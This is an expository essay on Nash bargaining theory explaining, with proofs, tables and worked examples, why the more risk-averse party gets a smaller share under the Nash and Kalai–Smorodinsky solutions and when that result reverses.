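# Risk Aversion as a Disadvantage in Nash Bargaining

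## Bargaining problems, utility and risk aversion

In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which people could all gain from an agreement but want different ones. A buyer and a seller haggling over a house face one, and so do a firm and a union. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash worked out a rule that selects a single agreement in any two-party problem of this kind. Economists still use the rule, and Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* (2023) cites recent studies that apply it to wages, prices between firms and their suppliers, and what insurers pay health care providers.

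Under Nash's rule, when two parties divide something, the party that dislikes risk more gets the smaller share, even if the agreement itself involves no risk. In *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, Rausser and Simon (2016) trace the first formal statements of this result to Alvin Roth in 1979 and to Richard Kihlstrom, Roth and David Schmeidler in 1981.

In the simplest case, two parties can split one unit of something divisible, such as a dollar, however they like. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. *Bargaining and Markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) uses this case to show what risk aversion does. Although the case involves no explicit chance, risk aversion matters because it affects the utility numbers to which Nash's rule is applied.

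### Utility

Those numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed them in the 1940s. If someone prefers a Cadillac to a Buick and a Buick to nothing, we know the order but not how far apart the three are. We can measure this with lotteries. We give "nothing" the utility 0 and the Cadillac the utility 1. If the person is indifferent between a Buick for sure and a 70% chance of the Cadillac (with a 30% chance of nothing), then the Buick has utility 0.7. As long as the person's choices among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, we can assign one set of utilities such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

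The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, though. As Nash points out, if *u* describes someone's preferences, then so does *au + b* for any positive *a*. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly have different zeros and units but describe the same temperatures. We therefore cannot tell who is better off by comparing one person's utility of 12 with another's utility of 5. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, stresses that nothing in the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework justifies such comparisons.

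Osborne and Rubinstein give two reasons for using these numbers even when the division involves no gambling. First, negotiators are unsure what the other side will do, and talks can break down, so the bargaining involves risk even when the agreement does not. Second, a theory that uses only each party's ranking of riskless outcomes has very little information to use. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) reports Lloyd Shapley's 1969 result that any rule for two parties that depends on rankings alone either lets one party dictate or always ends in disagreement.

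### What "more risk-averse" means

A fair coin flip pays 100 on heads and 0 on tails. If a person's utility for an amount *x* is *x*, the flip has an expected utility of 50, the same as a sure 50. Economists call that sure amount the certainty equivalent of the gamble. If the person's utility is instead the square root of *x*, heads has a utility of 10 and tails 0, so the expected utility is 5. A sure 25 also has a utility of 5, so this person would trade the gamble, which pays 50 on average, for any sure amount above 25.

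The difference comes from the shapes of the two functions. The first is a straight line, and economists call a person with such a function risk-neutral. The square root is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises. Going from 0 to 50 therefore adds more utility than going from 50 to 100, so losing the flip lowers utility by more than winning raises it.

To say that one person is *more* risk-averse than another takes a definition that covers every gamble and not just one coin flip. There are three common ones. Take two people with increasing utility functions *u* and *v*. The person with *u* is more risk-averse if:

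- *u* is an increasing concave transformation of *v*, meaning that *u(x) = h(v(x))* for some increasing concave function *h*;
- the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −*u″/u′*, is at least as high for *u* as for *v* at every amount *x*;
- for any gamble, the certainty equivalent under *u* is no higher than under *v*.

Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, proves that the three are equivalent for smooth functions. The concave transformation implies the certainty equivalent condition by Jensen's inequality, which states that the expected value of a concave function of a random variable is never more than the function of its expected value. Suppose a person with utility *v* is indifferent between a gamble and a sure amount. Since *u* is the concave function *h* applied to *v*, a person with utility *u* finds the gamble no better than that amount, so their certainty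 equivalent is that amount or less.

The Arrow–Pratt coefficient measures how sharply the utility function bends at a given point. Multiplying the function by ten multiplies its second derivative *u″* by ten but doesn't change the person's choices, so the coefficient divides by *u′* to cancel the scale. For the straight line the coefficient is 0 everywhere, and for the square root it is 1/(2*x*), so the square root represents more risk aversion by all three tests.

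Many pairs of utility functions cannot be ranked by risk aversion. The function 1 − *e*^(−*x*) has a coefficient of absolute risk aversion of 1 at every amount, while the square root's coefficient is above 1 for amounts below one half and below 1 for larger amounts. If two people have these utility functions, neither is more risk-averse than the other over the whole dollar. Crawford describes the ordering as partial for this reason, and theorems about "the more risk-averse party" don't apply to such a pair.

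### From a division to a set of utility pairs

Now put the straight line and the square root across the table from each other. One party, the neutral one, has a utility equal to its share. The other party, the cautious one, has a utility equal to the square root of its share. Kıbrıs uses the same pair of functions for an imaginary negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff rate. Some of the possible divisions of the dollar look like this:

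| Neutral party's share | Cautious party's share | Neutral party's utility | Cautious party's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we plot the two utility columns against each other and fill in every division in between, we get a curve that bulges away from the origin. The parties can reach any point on the curve by agreeing to a division, and any point under it by also agreeing to throw away some of the dollar. A bargaining problem in Nash's sense consists of this set of reachable utility pairs and the disagreement point, which is the pair the parties get if talks fail, here (0, 0). With two risk-neutral parties the curve would be a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and with two parties with square-root utility it would be a quarter circle.

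Nash requires the set to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Lotteries guarantee this, because a coin toss between two agreements gives each party the average of its two utilities. When parties with concave utilities divide a dollar, the set is convex even without lotteries.

Kıbrıs notes that this setup treats two physically different negotiations as the same problem if they produce the same utility set and disagreement point, and that critics of the theory have objected to this. They may have in mind cases like a business with two risk-neutral partners where, for technical reasons, paying the first partner *a* leaves √(1 − *a*) for the second. Neither partner is cautious, but the utility set is still exactly the one in the table, so every rule that uses only utility sets has to treat the second partner as it would treat the cautious party.

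### Nash's axioms and the product

Nash did not describe offers, threats or deadlines. He asked what conditions a sensible rule should meet and then showed that only one rule meets them. In the usual modern listing there are four:

- Efficiency: the parties never settle on one agreement when another would make both of them better off.
- Symmetry: if the set and the disagreement point look the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
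- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of a party's utility must not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the parties didn't choose must not change the agreement.

(Nash's paper numbers only three of these as assumptions about the bargain. Scale invariance comes in with the utility theory.)

The one rule that satisfies all four is the Nash solution. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the parties' utilities from an agreement and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for their utilities at disagreement. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than disagreement, the Nash solution is the one that maximises

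(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

Nash gives an example with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter small belongings. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Using the utilities in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, for a product of 56. If he also gave Jack a box, they would be 8 and 6, for a product of 48. The gains of 12 and 5 don't show that Bill did better than Jack. If all of Jack's utilities were multiplied by ten, his gain would be 50, but every product would also rise tenfold, so the same swap would still have the largest product.

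The proof first shifts the disagreement point to (0, 0) and rescales both utilities so that the point with the largest product is at (1, 1), which scale invariance allows. No reachable pair can then add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could also reach every point on the line between it and (1, 1), and the points nearest (1, 1) would have a product above 1, but 1 is the largest product available. The set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric region bounded by the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2. In that region, (1, 1) is the only solution that satisfies symmetry and efficiency. Going back to the original set removes only points that were not chosen, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives (1, 1) is the solution there too.

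The argument relies heavily on that last step, which is also the most disputed. Nash defends it by arguing that two people who would settle on some bargain anyway should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the other possible bargains. Osborne and Rubinstein are less sure, because if negotiators start from incompatible demands and then compromise, what each *could* have demanded may well affect the outcome.

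If two parties have the same utility function, the bargaining problem is symmetric and they split the dollar in half. Any uneven split must therefore come from a difference between their utility functions.

### Two other rules

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from a different set of four axioms. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity condition: if new options appear and the other party's best possible result stays the same, a party should not end up worse off. Write *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the highest utility each party could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement at which

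(*u*₁ − *d*₁) / (*m*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂) / (*m*₂ − *d*₂).

Each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for.

A more obvious idea would be to maximise the sum of the utilities. The trouble is the arbitrary unit: a party could multiply its declared utilities by a thousand and swamp the other. Pivato describes a repair, the relative utilitarian solution, which first rescales each party's utility to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at that party's best agreement. It then maximises

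(*u*₁ − *d*₁) / (*m*₁ − *d*₁) + (*u*₂ − *d*₂) / (*m*₂ − *d*₂).

More than one outcome can maximize this sum. When two risk-neutral parties divide a dollar, for instance, every split gives a sum of 1, so the rule doesn't determine which split to choose.

In the running example both utilities already range from 0 to 1, so the formulas are simple. If *x* is the neutral party's share, the Nash solution maximises *x*√(1 − *x*), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets *x* equal to √(1 − *x*), and the relative utilitarian solution maximises *x* + √(1 − *x*).

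### Prediction or advice

Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways to read rules like these. On the predictive reading, a rule describes what negotiators will do, and we should judge it by how well it fits real negotiations. On the normative reading, it is advice of the kind an arbitrator might give, and we should judge it by whether the agreements are good. The axioms need a different defence in each case. Efficiency, for example, is plausible as a prediction because rational people won't settle for a deal that both of them could improve, and as advice because an arbitrator shouldn't waste possible gains.

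Nash treats his solution both as a prediction and as a recommendation, writing of what each person "should expect to get" and, a few pages later, of "fair bargains". Others choose one reading. Osborne and Rubinstein state at the outset that they are not asking what a just agreement would be, while Pivato imagines an arbitrator with moral intuitions who has to choose among rules. The choice matters for risk aversion because experiments can test a prediction that the more cautious party gets a smaller share, but recommending that share requires explaining why a dislike of gambling is a reason to get less.

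The second question also arises for anyone who models a single agent as several bargaining parts, such as a person who gives some credence to each of two moral theories. The modeler chooses the bargaining rule, and scale-invariant rules are attractive because the parts' utilities have no common unit. But the outcomes under all three rules above still depend on how curved each utility function is, so a part could lose influence over what the agent does just because it is risk-averse.

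Peitler raises a separate problem that seems relevant here, in which an arbitrator has to give one indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash solution is to flip a coin. But under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a coin flip is worth the average of the two outcomes. An average can't be better than both, so an arbitrator who follows the axioms can't strictly prefer the flip to both outcomes. Peitler grants that people may value a public coin toss for its own sake, because it treats them alike, but argues that the problem remains once we set that aside. This may be acceptable for a committee, but it is more awkward for a model in which the parties together make up one agent, if that agent is also supposed to satisfy the axioms.

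## Why the Nash solution gives the more risk-averse party less

In the running example, a risk-neutral party and a party with square-root utility divide a dollar. The Nash solution maximises *x*√(1 − *x*), where *x* is the neutral party's share. Squaring the product doesn't move its peak, so we can maximise *x*²(1 − *x*). Its derivative, 2*x* − 3*x*², is zero at *x* = 2/3. The neutral party therefore gets 67 cents and the cautious party 33. The product of their utilities is 0.385, compared with 0.354 for an even split. Two risk-neutral parties would get 50 cents each, so the cautious party gets 17 cents less because its utility function is curved.

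Kıbrıs gets the same numbers in the tariff negotiation, where making the candidate country risk-averse moves the agreed rate from 1/2 to 1/3. The effect also occurs outside money and tariffs. In *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, Gómez (2003) has two people divide two goods. They rank bundles of the goods identically, but one person's utility is the square root of the other's, and the person with the square-root utility gets a third of each good.

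### The theorem

Roth (1979) and Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) proved that the same thing happens with any two utility functions that we can rank by risk aversion. Under the Nash solution, a party gets at least as much utility against the more risk-averse of two opponents as against the other. The mathematician Yakar Kannai had noticed this in 1977. De Koster, Peters and colleagues (1983), in *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions*, call any rule with this property risk sensitive.

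The theorem compares the unchanged party's utility against each of the two opponents because the opponents' own utilities have no common scale. When the parties are dividing a dollar, more for one is less for the other, so the more risk-averse opponent gets a smaller share. The more risk-averse of two parties also gets at most half, because a party would split the dollar evenly with an exact copy of itself, and replacing the copy with someone more risk-averse can only move the split in the original party's favour.

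The theorem assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, that disagreement leads to the same certain outcome whoever the opponent is, and that agreements are riskless. The last assumption matters because we describe a more risk-averse party by applying a concave function *k* to the old utilities. A sure outcome with an old utility of 0.5 has a new utility of *k*(0.5), but the new utility of a lottery is the average of *k* over the old utilities of its prizes, which is generally lower than *k* of their average. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that risk aversion can even be an advantage when an agreement might leave a party worse off than disagreement.

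### The proof

Write *s* for the share of the party whose risk aversion we are going to change, *u* for its utility function and *v* for its opponent's. Set both utilities to 0 at disagreement, which scale invariance allows. The Nash solution maximises *u*(*s*) × *v*(1 − *s*). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

*u*′(*s*) / *u*(*s*) = *v*′(1 − *s*) / *v*(1 − *s*).

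Each side of the equation is a party's marginal utility divided by its utility gain over disagreement. As *s* rises, the left side falls because *u* increases and its slope does not. The right side rises because the opponent's share shrinks, which reduces the opponent's utility gain without reducing its marginal utility. The two sides are therefore equal at only one value of *s*.

Now make the party more risk-averse by replacing *u* with *k*(*u*), where *k* is increasing and concave and *k*(0) = 0. By the chain rule, the left side becomes

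*k*′(*u*) *u*′ / *k*(*u*).

The graph of *k* shows how this compares with the old ratio, *u*′/*u*. The graph starts at the origin and flattens as it rises. The straight line from the origin to any point on the graph has slope *k*(*u*)/*u*, and the tangent at that point has slope *k*′(*u*). Because the graph flattens, the tangent is no steeper than the line, so *k*(*u*) ≥ *u* *k*′(*u*). The new ratio is therefore no higher than the old one.

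At the old agreement, the left side of Nash's condition is therefore lower than the right side, or equal to it. If it is lower, only a smaller *s* makes the two sides equal again. In the running example, *k* is the square root, so the ratio drops from 1/*s* to 1/(2*s*) and the cautious party's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

De Koster and colleagues prove the theorem without calculus, directly from the axioms. They suppose that greater risk aversion moves the agreement from A to some B that the party likes better. They scale the party's new utility function to match the old one at disagreement and at B. Since the new function is a concave transformation of the old, it is at least as high everywhere between those two points, including at A. The old utility pairs for A, B and the agreements between them, along with mixtures of these and disagreement, form a smaller bargaining problem. All of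 these pairs are reachable in the old problem, and also in the new one if the party can throw some utility away. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, cutting the old problem down to the smaller one leaves A as the solution, and cutting the new problem down leaves B. The smaller problem would then have two solutions, but the rule picks only one, so the supposition is false.

This version depends on the most disputed of Nash's axioms but doesn't use symmetry, so it also covers the weighted Nash solutions. These represent unequal bargaining power by raising one party's gain to a power *p* and the other's to 1 − *p*. Extra bargaining power can make up for risk aversion but doesn't remove its effect. In the running example, the cautious party would need a weight of 2/3 to get an even split.

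### The risk of breakdown

The ratio *u*′/*u* shows how much risk a party will accept to get slightly more: the highest acceptable chance that talks collapse is roughly the extra amount multiplied by *u*′/*u*. Suppose a party can take 50 cents for sure or hold out for 51 cents, with some chance that talks collapse and it gets nothing. A risk-neutral party would hold out if the chance of collapse were below 1 in 51, or about 2%. The party with square-root utility would accept a chance of only about 1%.

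Nash's condition is therefore met when both parties would accept the same risk of breakdown to gain one more cent. At 50 cents each, the neutral party would accept twice as much risk as the cautious one. When the neutral party gets 67 cents and the cautious one gets 33, both would accept a risk of about 1.5%. Each party accepts less risk when it has more to lose, so shifting money from the cautious party to the neutral one brings the two risks together.

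*Fear of Ruin* (Foncel and Treich, 2005) studies the inverse of this ratio, *u*/*u*′, which the economists Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz introduced in 1977 and called the fear of ruin. Someone who faces a small probability *p* of losing everything would pay roughly *p* times their fear of ruin to remove the risk. If each party held 50 cents and had a 1% chance of losing it, the neutral party would pay half a cent and the cautious party a whole cent. The paper describes bargaining as a series of such gambles, in which each party stakes what it has won so far against a little more. *Bargaining and boldness* (Burgos, Grant and Kajii) derives a similar balance, called equal marginal boldness, from a model in which several people make offers and talks can break down.

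Nobody in Nash's model makes offers or runs any risk, so this is an interpretation of the formula, not part of the proof.

The theorem also holds under a weaker condition than greater risk aversion in the Arrow–Pratt sense. The proof used only the fact that *k*(*u*) is at least *u* *k*′(*u*), which Foncel and Treich show is equivalent to having more fear of ruin at every amount. We couldn't rank √*x* and 1 − *e*^(−*x*) by risk aversion earlier, but their fears of ruin are 2*x* and *e*^*x* − 1, and the first is larger at every amount up to a dollar. If two parties with these utilities divide a dollar, the one with square-root utility therefore gets less, about 41 cents to the other's 59.

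### How much smaller the share gets

We can work out the size of the disadvantage for a whole family of utility functions. Let the cautious party's utility be its share raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1, so that a lower *a* means more risk aversion. Its ratio *u*′/*u* is then *a*/*s*. A risk-neutral opponent's ratio is 1/(1 − *s*). Setting these equal gives

*s* = *a* / (1 + *a*).

The second column below gives the party's certainty equivalent for a coin flip over the whole dollar.

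| Exponent *a* | Sure amount worth a coin flip for the dollar | Share against a risk-neutral party | Utility of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 25 cents | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| 1/4 | 6 cents | 1/5 | 0.67 |
| 1/10 | 0.1 cents | 1/11 | 0.79 |

If the opponent's utility is also a power function, with exponent *b*, the first party's share is *a*/(*a* + *b*). This share depends only on the ratio of the two exponents, so two extremely risk-averse people with the same exponent still split the dollar evenly.

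In the last column of the table, the party's utility goes up as its share goes down. This is because the scale runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole dollar, and a few cents take a very risk-averse party most of the way to 1. The party with exponent 1/10 would turn down a 75% chance of the whole dollar to keep its 9 cents. As before, we can't compare its utility of 0.79 with a risk-neutral party's 0.50.

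Gómez gives a proof that the Nash solution always leaves each party with at least half of its highest possible utility. Because the utility set is convex, a straight line through the Nash solution separates it from all the points with a larger product of utilities. This line meets each axis at twice that party's utility from the solution, so neither party can get more than double what the solution gives it. In money, this means that a party always gets at least the sure amount it values as much as a coin flip for the whole dollar. For very risk-averse parties this is a weak guarantee, as the second column shows.

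The formula also assumes that the party has nothing if talks fail. If it already has a dollar and its utility is the square root of its total wealth, its share against a risk-neutral party is about 48 cents, compared with 33 cents if it starts with nothing. If it already has ten dollars, it gets 49.7 cents. The theorem holds in all of these cases, but the disadvantage is large only when the stakes are large compared with what the party would have anyway, or when the party judges gains on their own and ignores its other wealth.

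### Three or more parties

With more than two parties, the Nash solution maximises the product of everyone's utility gains. If each party's utility is a power of its share, each party's fraction of the dollar is its exponent divided by the sum of all the exponents. Three risk-neutral parties get a third of the dollar each. If one of them has square-root utility instead, the exponents are 1, 1 and 1/2, so the shares are 40, 40 and 20 cents. If two of them do, the shares are 50, 25 and 25 cents, so a risk-averse party gets more when another party is also risk-averse.

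When the parties are dividing a single good, the argument extends beyond power functions. At the solution, all parties have the same ratio of marginal utility to utility gained. Making one party more risk-averse lowers its ratio at every share. The common ratio must then fall, because if it stayed the same or rose, the more risk-averse party's share would shrink and no other share would grow, leaving some of the good undivided. The other parties' ratios fall only if their shares grow, so each of them gets more.

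Negotiations among more than two parties are harder to analyse because the other parties may disagree among themselves, so one party's loss needn't benefit all of them. Nielsen (1984), *Risk sensitivity in bargaining with more than two participants*, considers riskless agreements among any number of parties. Gómez credits that paper with the proof that a party's Nash outcome still improves as that party becomes less risk-averse. Lahiri (1988), *Risk Sensitivity in Bargaining and A Monotone Solution to Nashs bargaining Problem*, proves for a different rule that one party's greater risk aversion helps all of its opponents, and describes this as parallel to the results for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

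### Which risks count

The theorem compares two people, one of whom is more risk-averse than the other over every possible gamble. Rausser and Simon relax this condition slightly and find that the result can reverse.

They start from a condition for one party to be a tougher bargainer than another, meaning that it would get a larger share against the same opponent. The condition uses elasticity, the percentage by which a party's utility rises when its share rises by 1%, or *s* *u*′/*u* in symbols. If a first party would reach some agreement with the opponent, a second party would get a larger share than the first exactly when its elasticity at that agreement is higher. For the power functions above, the elasticity is the exponent *a*, which is why the shares were in proportion to the exponents.

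Elasticity at a given share depends on how steep the utility curve is there and how high it has climbed since disagreement. What the curve does at larger shares is irrelevant. Rausser and Simon conclude that if one party is more averse than another to gambles among outcomes no better than the agreement the other would reach, that is enough to make it the weaker Nash bargainer. (In the manuscript posted by the University of California, their Proposition 3 names the more risk-averse party as the *tougher* one. This appears to be a slip. The proof leads to the opposite conclusion, and so does the next proposition, which they present as a corollary.)

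Attitudes to gambles among good outcomes, by contrast, tell us nothing about who is tougher. Rausser and Simon illustrate this with a utility function that shoots up over the first sliver of the dollar and then almost levels off. Their formula has a parameter *n*:

- up to a share of 1/*n*, utility is (*n* − 1)*s*;
- above 1/*n*, utility is (*n* + *s* − 2)/(*n* − 1).

With *n* = 100, the kink is at one cent. The first cent raises this party's utility from 0 to 0.99, and the other 99 cents together add 0.01. Above one cent the curve is a straight line, so the party is risk-neutral about any gamble that is sure to leave it with at least a cent. The party with square-root utility is risk-averse about all of those gambles, so it would look more cautious on most tests.

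Against a risk-neutral opponent, however, the square-root party gets 33 cents and the kinked party gets one. With that cent secured, the kinked party would accept only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of breakdown to get a second. Rausser and Simon say such a party "desperately wants to achieve an agreement" but hardly cares which one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives the kinked party one cent.

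The example is extreme, but the general result doesn't need a kink. Rausser and Simon consider a broad family of smooth, concave utility functions in which no pair of bargainers would agree on a share below some minimum. They prove that for almost any bargainer in the family and any threshold below that minimum, there is a second bargainer who is more risk-averse than the first about all gambles with outcomes above the threshold, yet tougher against every opponent in the family under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

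The second bargainer's utility curve is the first one's moved down slightly, and by more at small shares than at large ones. This bends the curve more above the threshold, so the second bargainer is more averse to gambles there. But the curve is also lower and steeper at any share the parties might agree on, and both changes raise its elasticity. This means a mediocre deal is less of an improvement on no deal, so the second bargainer is more willing to risk losing it.

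The threshold can be as close to zero as we like. At exactly zero, the second bargainer would have to be more risk-averse over the entire range, and the original theorem would make it the weaker one. If we scale both utility functions to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 for the whole dollar, the curve of a party that is more risk-averse over the entire range has to lie above the other's, but it can lie far below if we leave out even a tiny range at the bottom.

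A party with a higher utility curve can get more under the Nash solution, although it always gets less under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Rausser and Simon draw two curves that are steep at first and then nearly flat. The first levels off just before an even split, and the second, which is higher throughout, levels off just after. Two parties with the first curve split the dollar evenly. If one of them had the second curve instead, it would get more than half, because its utility at an even split would be almost the same but still rising steeply.

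Rausser and Simon offer two readings of their result. Perhaps economists have made too much of the original theorem, since a tiny change in its assumptions undoes it. Or perhaps gambles that include breakdown differ in kind from gambles among possible deals, and "almost all risks" is a misleading description of a comparison that leaves out breakdown. The second reading seems better to me, given the role of breakdown in Nash's condition. A threshold of one cent excludes only 1% of the dollar, but it excludes every gamble between a deal and no deal, and those are the gambles that *u*′/*u* measures. An experimenter who measured people's risk aversion using only lotteries whose prizes all beat disagreement could therefore be wrong about which party gets more.

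## The same comparison under Kalai–Smorodinsky and other rules

Rejecting independence of irrelevant alternatives, a disputed axiom on which the Nash solution depends, does not remove the cautious party's disadvantage. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates that axiom, but Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler prove in their second theorem that it is still risk sensitive, meaning that a party never loses when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

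### The Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem

Keep the notation of the Nash proof, in which *u* is the utility function of the party with share *s* and *v* is its opponent's. This time, scale both utilities to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 for the whole dollar. Each party's utility is then also the fraction it gets of its largest possible gain, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the split at which

*u*(*s*) = *v*(1 − *s*).

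Making one party more cautious replaces its utility *u* with *k*(*u*), where *k* is increasing and concave. The new utility also has to run from 0 to 1, so *k*(0) = 0 and *k*(1) = 1. A concave graph never drops below the straight line between two of its points, and the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is the diagonal, so *k*(*u*) ≥ *u*. The more cautious party's curve is therefore at least as high as the old one at every share. Rausser and Simon derive the theorem from the same fact.

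At the old split, the party's fraction of its best gain is therefore at least as large as its opponent's. If it is larger, *s* must fall to make the two fractions equal again. In the running example, an even split gives the party with square-root utility 71% of its best gain and the risk-neutral party 50%. Moving 12 cents to the risk-neutral party brings both to 62%.

We can also read these fractions as gambles. A utility of 0.62 means that a party is indifferent between its share and a 62% chance of the whole dollar. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, this is true of both parties, even though the neutral party's share is 62 cents and the cautious party's is only 38. Nash's condition involved a much smaller gamble, in which a party risks breakdown for one more cent.

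### How much the cautious party loses

Peitler compares the three rules geometrically. The utility pairs, plotted on the 0-to-1 scale, form a curve, and each point on it is one corner of a rectangle whose opposite corner is the origin. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the point where the rectangle is a square, the Nash solution is where its area is largest, and the relative utilitarian solution is where its perimeter is longest.

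The table gives a cautious party's share of the dollar against a risk-neutral opponent. The second column shows how cautious each party is by giving the sure amount it values as much as a coin flip for the whole dollar.

| Party's utility | Worth of the coin flip | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (risk-neutral) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | any split |
| √*x* | 0.250 | 0.382 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
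| *x*^(1/4) | 0.063 | 0.276 | 0.200 | 0.157 |
| 1 − *e*^(−*x*) | 0.380 | 0.438 | 0.443 | 0.459 |
| 1 − *e*^(−5*x*) | 0.137 | 0.263 | 0.301 | 0.323 |

Every cautious party in the table gets less than an equal share under every rule. The rule that is best for the cautious party depends on its utility function. For the two root functions, it gets the most under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the least under the relative utilitarian solution. For the two exponential functions, the order is reversed.

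*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on game theory and reinforcement learning, works through the square-root case under the title "Risk aversion is punished by one axiom and protected by another". The shares it calculates are right, but "protected" is too strong. The cautious party still loses 12 cents under Kalai–Smorodinsky compared with an even split, while it loses 17 under Nash. In the exponential rows it loses more under Kalai–Smorodinsky than under Nash, so the rule doesn't reliably reduce the loss.

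This is because the Nash solution does not depend on the utility curve above the agreement, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on how the agreement compares with the whole dollar. If the curve flattens out above the agreement, the agreement gives the party a larger fraction of the utility it would get from the whole dollar. Much of the square root's bending is near zero, while 1 − *e*^(−5*x*) still bends a lot at larger shares.

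Adding parties can also change which rule gives the cautious party less. Suppose a party with square-root utility divides a dollar with two risk-neutral parties. Under Nash, it gets 20 cents. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, all three must get the same fraction *f* of their largest possible utility gain, so each risk-neutral party gets a share of *f* and the cautious party gets *f*². The shares add up to one dollar when *f* is about 0.414, so the cautious party gets about 17 cents. With nine risk-neutral parties, it gets about 5 cents under Nash and about 1 cent under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

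A scale-invariant rule can respond to risk aversion, as the Nash solution does, because the Arrow–Pratt coefficient doesn't depend on the unit of utility either. Garrido-Merchán blames the cautious party's loss on scale invariance, arguing incorrectly that because of this axiom the Nash solution "cannot see how risk averse anyone is". He also says incorrectly that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives up scale invariance. It gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the formal definition in his monograph implies.

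### Which rules are risk sensitive

In *Risk properties*, Peters (1992) finds it intuitive that a player's risk aversion should help the other players, but surprising that bargaining solutions "almost generically" confirm this.

De Koster and colleagues' proof for the Nash solution, described earlier, uses only Nash's axioms other than symmetry, plus the condition that no party ends up worse off than at disagreement. Any rule that meets these four conditions is therefore risk sensitive. They also show that the only such rules are the weighted Nash solutions and two extreme rules, each of which always gives one particular party as much as it can get without making the other worse off than at disagreement. Risk sensitivity is a weak requirement, since even a rule that always gives one party the whole dollar meets it. That party never loses when its opponent becomes more cautious.

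The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution isn't one of these rules, so its risk sensitivity needs another explanation. De Koster and colleagues report that Ehud Kalai noticed the same style of proof works if we replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with two weaker conditions. One is that letting the parties throw utility away must not change the agreement. The other is that the agreement must not move in the second party's favour when the options that disappear are all better for the second party and worse for the first than the current agreement, and the options that appear are all better for the first and worse for the second than the current agreement.

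The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution meets both conditions. A change of this kind never lowers the first party's largest possible gain or raises the second's. At the old agreement, the first party therefore gets no larger a fraction of its largest possible gain than the second gets of its own, so any change in the agreement must favour the first party.

Peters and Tijs showed in 1981 that efficiency and scale invariance alone do not guarantee that risk aversion is a disadvantage. They conjectured that adding continuity, which means that small changes in the bargaining problem never make the agreement jump, would be enough. In 1983, de Koster and colleagues, including Peters and Tijs, published a counterexample.

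Their rule first scales both utilities to run from 0 to 1 and finds the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, where both parties have the same utility, *r*. If *r* is at least 7/12, the rule selects that solution. If *r* is lower, it selects the efficient agreement that gives the first party a utility of 7/6 − *r*. The two parts of the rule give the same agreement when *r* is 7/12, so the outcome doesn't jump there.

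When two risk-neutral parties divide a dollar, *r* is 1/2, so the first party gets 2/3 of the dollar. Suppose the second party is instead risk-averse, and its utility is 7/5 of its share up to a share of 5/12, then rises more slowly in a straight line to 1. Then *r* and the first party's share are both 7/12. Becoming more risk-averse has raised the second party's share from 33 cents to 42.

This rule is contrived and asymmetric, since it gives one of two identical risk-neutral parties twice as much as the other, but it is still a counterexample to the conjecture.

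### Rules that compare utilities

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that any efficient, risk-sensitive rule must be scale-invariant, but scale invariance alone doesn't make a rule risk sensitive.

A straight line counts as concave, so multiplying or dividing a party's utility by ten is a concave transformation. Under a risk-sensitive rule, the opponent can't lose from either change. But each change undoes the other, so if the opponent gained from one, it would lose from the other. The opponent's utility therefore stays the same. Only one efficient utility pair gives the opponent that utility, so the party's own utility changes only by the same factor of ten. The same argument applies to adding a constant.

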